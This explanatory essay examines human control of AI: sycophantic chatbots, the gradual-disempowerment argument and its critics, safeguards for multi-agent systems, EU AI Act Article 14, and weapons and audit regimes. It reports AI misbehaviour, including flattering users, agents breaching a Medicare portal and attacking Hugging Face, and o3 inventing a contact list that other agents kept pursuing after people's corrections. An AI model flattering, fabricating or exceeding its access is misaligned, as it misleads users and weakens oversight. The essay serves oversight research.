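If Cara asks a chatbot whether she was right to shout at her sister, a flattering answer may only make her surer of what she already thinks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, reports a live experiment on conflicts like hers. On the study's rating scales, people who received flattering answers rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right than those who didn't. They were also less willing to repair the relationship and more willing to use the chatbot again, each by about half a point.

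A survey that measured only whether people had switched sides would miss this effect. It matters for autonomy because the flattered person becomes less likely to reconsider her view. On a relational account of autonomy, she is also harmed because she may lose touch with the sister who would have disagreed with her.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over whole societies even if no AI system disobeys anyone or tries to seize power. Harari also expects AI to take over institutions from within, but this argument doesn't depend on his claim that AI is a new kind of participant. Its premises are:

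1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI systems become better or cheaper at that work, competition will push companies and governments to use them instead of people.
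4. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less, and AI systems will pursue any harmful incentives these institutions already have more effectively.
5. Lost influence in one area makes it harder to defend influence in the others, until people can no longer recover it.

The argument applies most clearly to the state. Governments need workers who pay taxes, soldiers and police who may refuse an order, and officials who apply the law with some discretion. Suppose a state collects 100 billion euros a year, 75 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. A strike that halves these taxes for a month costs the state about 3.1 billion. If AI companies come to pay 90 billion and people only 10 billion, the same strike costs about 0.4 billion, and the strikers have much less power to make the government listen.

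Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. These states make the mechanism plausible but don't show that it is inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still firmly democratic, probably in part because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry.

One argument about culture is that ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, such a belief could survive despite the harm it does to people.

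### Who owns the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic, grants that people may stop earning wages but denies that AI systems will therefore get the money. It points out that people own the companies, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily.

Suppose a country's yearly income is 100 billion euros, of which 60 billion is wages and 40 billion goes to owners. (Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.) AI then takes over all the work and doubles output. Owners now receive all 200 billion, and wages fall to zero. People still receive every euro between them, as the critic predicts, but a family that owns no shares has lost its entire income. A 50 per cent tax on owners' income would raise 100 billion, more than all wages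 before the change. Most families could therefore end up better off or destitute, depending on what the state does.

*Also very rough response*, a thread in which some of the people who wrote the paper comment on the notes, makes this its main reply. Property rights and taxes both depend on enforcement by the state, which by then has less reason to care what citizens want. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but someone who lives only on investments or state payments can't if those stop.

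The critic accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated. The remaining disagreement is over whether the few people at the top would lose control too, which may not matter much to someone who owns nothing. The critic guesses that, if developers have made AI systems do what people want, that loss of control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims.

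### Whether votes and laws would keep their force

Citizens wouldn't lose the vote just because they lost their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. Defenders of the argument can answer that those states still depend on younger workers, who expect to be pensioners one day. That dependence would disappear if AI did nearly all the work.

*Also very rough response* replies that formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way knowing what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the history of monarchy is a better model for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual one, and it suggests that those who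 hold formal power usually notice when someone is taking it from them.

Laws could require officials to serve the public even when the state no longer needs the public's work. But someone has to write, interpret and enforce these laws, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of this. Citizens may then need an AI system just to understand their rights. The critic sees little harm in that if the system is truthful and acts for the citizen, and proposes giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests.

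It also matters whom a government's AI systems obey. If they serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving decisions they had no part in. If they serve the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. This dilemma comes from the thread, and the critic responds by asking why officials wouldn't see the danger coming and change the systems' aims. Officials could do that only if they kept the competence and the technical means.

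### Whether institutions would check one another

Governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and attitudes. Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer needs their taxes.

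The critic thinks coordination should be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that breaks an agreement, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. One of the paper's authors replies in the thread that even parties who would all gain from cooperating may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also knowingly accept losing control later in exchange for a century of wealth and power, and press more cautious rivals to do the same.

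Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to respond to what they believe is coming by forming movements, resisting AI and fighting over it, perhaps well before it can do most work. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that such expectations could cause.

This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police to predict and prevent protests. The critic argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, but this is true only if people act while strikes, votes and refusals to obey still have consequences for institutions.

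Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of output, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. The second premise would look much weaker if labour's share fell far below 60 per cent in several democracies and their governments remained as responsive to voters as before. It would look stronger if those governments instead began to neglect schools and restrict protest, although by then it might be harder to respond.

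## Technical and legal means of keeping control

A society relies on votes, strikes and courts to keep control of its institutions. Keeping control of a particular AI system also takes more ordinary tools, such as a payment limit, a log and a stop command, and sometimes a law that requires someone to provide them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares these tools to road safety measures. A developer can train an agent to behave well, as an instructor trains a driver. People can also build safeguards around the agent, as a city builds traffic lights and roundabouts, and these can prevent accidents even when the training was poor.

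Ana's choice of tools depends on whose agents are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can apply any control it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents meet under shared rules, such as a marketplace's terms. Each organisation controls only its own agents, so the marketplace has to control what passes between them. In open environments there is no common authority, and an organisation can restrict its own agents, treat all others as potentially hostile, or join voluntary standards. Ana may misjudge which tier she is in. She runs the agents that answer her letters, so she may assume she controls every agent involved, but a customer may have used an agent to write the letter,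 and she does not control that one.

### Before an agent acts

A permission sets which tools and data an agent may use, and software outside the model enforces it. Ana's letter-answering agents need to read orders but not change prices. Somebody has to work out what each agent needs, and a tightly restricted agent can't improvise when a customer asks for something unusual. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly accepted this drawback for agents that deal with the public, and gave those agents narrow jobs such as extracting information from documents.

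Permissions can fail when agents pass work to one another. An agent that isn't allowed to pay refunds can send the request to one that is, and the second agent may treat it as already approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking every sensitive action against the authority a person has given, and narrowing that authority each time an agent delegates. For example, if a purchasing agent with a limit of 1,000 euros starts five helpers and each inherits the full limit, together they can spend 5,000 euros. Making the helpers share the limit keeps the total at 1,000 euros.

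Authority can also change during a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at 20,000 dollars, then lowers it to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A check at the moment of purchase would have prevented this.

Limiting how fast an agent can act gives people time to notice a fault. If an agent can pay one refund a second and a supervisor takes ten minutes to spot an error, 600 wrong refunds may go out. With a limit of ten an hour, evenly spaced, one or two would. But the same limit would make the last of 50 customers owed refunds after a faulty delivery wait about five hours.

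Ana should also test her agents before an update, and test them together, because agents that work well separately can fail as a group. The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be in any of four relevant states, five agents have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations and ten have more than a million. Identical runs can also end differently, so testers have to repeat them. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in 100, they need about 300 runs without a failure.

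Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in an isolated environment, then introducing faults such as delayed replies and contradictory results. Even a thorough test goes out of date. A booking agent may pass in a market with a handful of other agents, then six months later compete with dozens for the same places. Ana also can't run her own tests on a supplier's agent unless the supplier agrees to a joint exercise.

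### While agents are working

An agent identifier works somewhat like a car's number plate. Chan and colleagues want it to identify an instance, one running copy with its own user, memory and tools, because two copies of the same model can behave very differently. The identifier can also link the instance to a person or company responsible for it. A trusted body could keep that name private and release it only for purposes such as a court case. But that body would hold a great deal of sensitive information, and a leak could expose whistleblowers or help criminals find valuable targets.

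Identifiers are of little use if most agents lack them or if anyone can create thousands. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. No organisation has the standing to issue identities to every agent on the internet. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent through the company that supplies it, which would remove the need to register every agent in advance. This depends on the supplier's cooperation, and an agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no supplier to ask.

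People also need to be able to read what agents tell one another. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without giving the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is a head-office executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the empty fields show what is missing, and the booking agent can ask before it pays.

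Such forms take work to design and can't anticipate everything. Two companies can also mean different things by the same field. One might use "deadline" for the day goods leave a warehouse, and the other for the day they arrive. A readable explanation attached to a handoff may not match how the model reached its decision.

A map of who influences whom can reveal links that nobody planned, such as those between the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. To be useful, the map has to include the documents agents read and change, and record where each came from, because a map based only on messages would miss false beliefs that spread through shared files. One spread this way in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with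 a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

Reviewing only irreversible actions takes much less time than reviewing everything. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, the 20 agents that created ten hours of review work every hour would create only about five minutes of it. Someone still has to sort the actions correctly, and reviewers make mistakes even with a short queue. Reid and colleagues therefore add a clearance period, during which either side can cancel a transaction before it takes effect. This delays every order, including the correct ones.

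Automatic halts don't need a reviewer. American stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, pause again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. A five-second pause helped to end the Flash Crash.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose Ana's agents pay an average of five refunds an hour, arriving at random, over 2,000 working hours a year. Halting them after more than ten refunds in an hour would cause about 27 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to more than 15 would reduce that to about one every seven years, but a fault that produces 12 refunds an hour could then run all day.

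A halt can also leave part of a system running. If Ana shuts down an agent that has started helpers, the helpers may carry on, so the stop command has to reach them too, and each helper should have a time limit in case the command doesn't reach it. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several marketplaces, and Reid and colleagues think it is unclear whether an operator who tried would have legal protection for the interruption. Stopping a vehicle abruptly can itself be dangerous.

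### After something has gone wrong

A log lets an investigator reconstruct what happened if it distinguishes between running copies of an agent. Reid and colleagues give three reasons an investigator may still not find the cause. Part of the record may be missing, or the decisive step may be hard to identify in a complete record. Better logging solves these two problems but not the third, which is that there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions.

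When several companies are involved, each can mark its part of the log with a digital signature that only it can produce but anyone can check. The signature commits the company to its version of events but doesn't prove that version is true. Detailed logs also contain customers' information, which the company has to protect.

Incident reports matter because the people who run an agent often can't see its effects on others. The owner of the Medicare portal heard about OpenAI's agent 83 days after the breach. Chan and colleagues suggest that other agents, as well as people, should be able to report harm. A reporting office would then need a way to filter out false reports, which agents can write convincingly and in large numbers. Companies may also withhold reports to protect their reputations. Aviation encourages reports by keeping them confidential, but a confidential report isn't enough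 to hold anyone to account.

Reversal requires a saved earlier state and someone with the authority to restore it. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and programmers can return software to an earlier version. Reversible sales make it harder for a shop to predict how much stock it needs, because any sale might be undone. Reversal is impossible when an agent has injured someone through a robot, and often impossible once data have reached another company.

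Easy reversal can also make people careless. If a bank refunds every mistake Ana's agent makes, she has less reason to supervise it. Chan and colleagues propose handling this as insurers do, by charging a premium or making the customer pay part of each loss.

Liability can compensate people when an agent's action can't be reversed, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to adopt the other measures. It requires an identifiable person or company with enough money to pay, so it doesn't work when nobody can find the agent's owner. It is also difficult to apply when many companies each contributed a little to the harm. Insurers can provide the money, and could base their prices on how often supervisors reject an agent's actions.

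### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can qualify in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that certain other EU laws regulate, such as a lift. Or its intended use may fall within one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including education, employment and the administration of justice. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk.

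The list can treat similar systems differently. It includes a model that scores Ana's personal creditworthiness but not the model that refused her company a loan, because the entry covers only natural persons.

Suppose Ana buys a program that ranks job applicants, which is a listed use. Under the Act, the company that developed the program is the provider and Ana's company is the deployer. Gita supervises the program. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text in five paragraphs.

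Paragraph 1 requires a design, including suitable screens and controls, that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can't sell a program that makes oversight impossible and leave Ana to solve the problem.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If recruiters are likely to use the ranking to decide whom to dismiss, the provider has to consider that use too.

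Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might build in a pause before rejections go out and tell Ana to have a second person read a sample.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable Gita to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results.
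- Remain aware that she may rely on it too much.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

Under paragraph 5, a deployer of a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though a false match in these areas could do great harm.

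The Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced in part in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override. These are similar to the permissions and spending limits that engineers recommend.

Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may supervise, or require testing how many errors that person catches. It calls for supervisors to be aware of automation bias, but people who know about a bias may still have it. The article is also poorly suited to AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and stable risks, while an agent may use new tools and work for long periods with little supervision.

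None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act's original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection.

### Machines, vehicles and weapons

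The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with physical movement. A machine that learns or acts with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A self-driving mobile machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information, stop and restart the machine, or move it to a safe position. These rules are much more specific than Article 14, partly because it is easier to define where a machine may move than to define a fair ranking of applicants.

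UN rules on automated driving also started with a narrow task, keeping a car in its lane. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires such a system to ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and to stop the car safely if the driver doesn't respond. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general. The draft relies more on the manufacturer, which has to present evidence that the system is safe, manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and report on its performance in traffic. This approach suits a driverless taxi better, since nobody in the car can take over.

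Governments have agreed on much less for weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference of states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

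Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Supporters have more success in bodies that decide by majority. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

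The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says a binding agreement is still possible. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons yet, so how much control a soldier must have depends only on the general laws of war and each country's policy.

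### Audits by agreement and by law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

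A voluntary agreement can start at once because it doesn't need a legislature's approval. It is weakest when complying would force a company to delay a profitable product. Illinois law requires audits, and a company can't simply withdraw from that requirement as it could from the accord.

In either case, the value of an audit depends on the auditor. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, which certified the privacy policies of websites but often carried out no checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest sites may have had the most to gain from a seal of approval. Chan and colleagues therefore want auditors to be supervised and to disclose how they work. With AI agents, nobody yet knows how to guarantee some of the properties that customers would most like certified, which also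 limits what an audit can offer.

### One order and three companies

Suppose Ana tells her purchasing agent to order 50 packs of paper. It places the order with a wholesaler's sales agent, and a courier company's robot makes the delivery. The wholesaler sells paper in cartons of ten packs, and its agent reads "50" as 50 cartons, so Ana's company is now buying 500 packs. The robot needs ten trips, and on the third it knocks down a pedestrian.

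| | Ana's company | Wholesaler | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Purchasing agent | Sales agent | Delivery robot |
| Legal duty to supervise it | None under Article 14 | None under Article 14 | Probably rules on machinery, which require a supervisory function |
| What the company can stop | New orders, and payment if it hasn't cleared | Packing and dispatch | The robot |
| What its records show | Ana's instruction and the order sent | The order received and how the agent read it | The robot's route and safety decisions |

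Neither agent is likely to be high-risk, because buying paper isn't a listed use and the agents aren't safety components. So the robot gets the closest legal supervision, although the mistake began with the agents. The robot's supervisor has no reason to question ten trips to the same address.

By the time Ana sees the third load arrive, her agent has finished its work, so stopping it achieves nothing. The wholesaler can stop the remaining loads, and the courier can stop the robot, which may first have to move off a crossing. Nobody can stop the whole order. If Ana can reach only the wholesaler's sales agent, she may not find anyone with the power to act before the robot returns.

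Each company also holds only part of the record. Ana's log shows an order for 50, and the wholesaler's shows a sale of 50, so both look correct. An investigator would need to know how each agent interpreted the number. Tax law normally requires the companies to keep the invoice, but an invoice for 500 packs doesn't show how the misunderstanding arose.

A marketplace could prevent most of this through its terms. It could define "quantity" for all participants and make both agents confirm "500 packs in 50 cartons" before the sale. It could also hold the order for two hours so that Ana could cancel, though her paper would then arrive two hours later. All three companies could be required to use the same identifier for the order in their signed logs. If the companies deal directly on the open internet, they have to agree to all this by contract, and small companies rarely have time to negotiate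 a contract for paper.

The pedestrian's injury is a separate question. The robot might have hit her on its first trip even if the order had been correct, so the courier and the manufacturer have to explain the collision. The wrong quantity increased her exposure to the robot but doesn't excuse a failure to stop.

### Whether oversight duties blame the wrong people

Critics argue that such laws can shift blame from the companies that design a system to an employee who has little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this employee a "moral crumple zone", because the employee absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

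The death of Elaine Herzberg is the standard example. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also reduced the number of people in the car from two to one, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

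The AI Act could have a similar effect. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person in charge followed the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and a long manual that requires Gita to examine every case carefully may protect the provider better than it protects applicants, especially if she has 30 seconds per case.

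Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 places its duties on the provider, not on Gita. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If Ana gives Gita more cases than anyone could read, Ana's company has probably broken the law. Without these rules, the company could leave Gita unable to override the program and still expect her to deal with the complaints.

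The reply is right about the text, but Gita has to be able to prove her working conditions. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and recording how many approvals she makes an hour, how long she spends on each and how many planted errors she catches. If the workload passed the maximum, the company would have to slow the system down or add staff. With those figures, a court could see that Gita had 30 seconds for the case she got wrong, and find out who decided that was enough.
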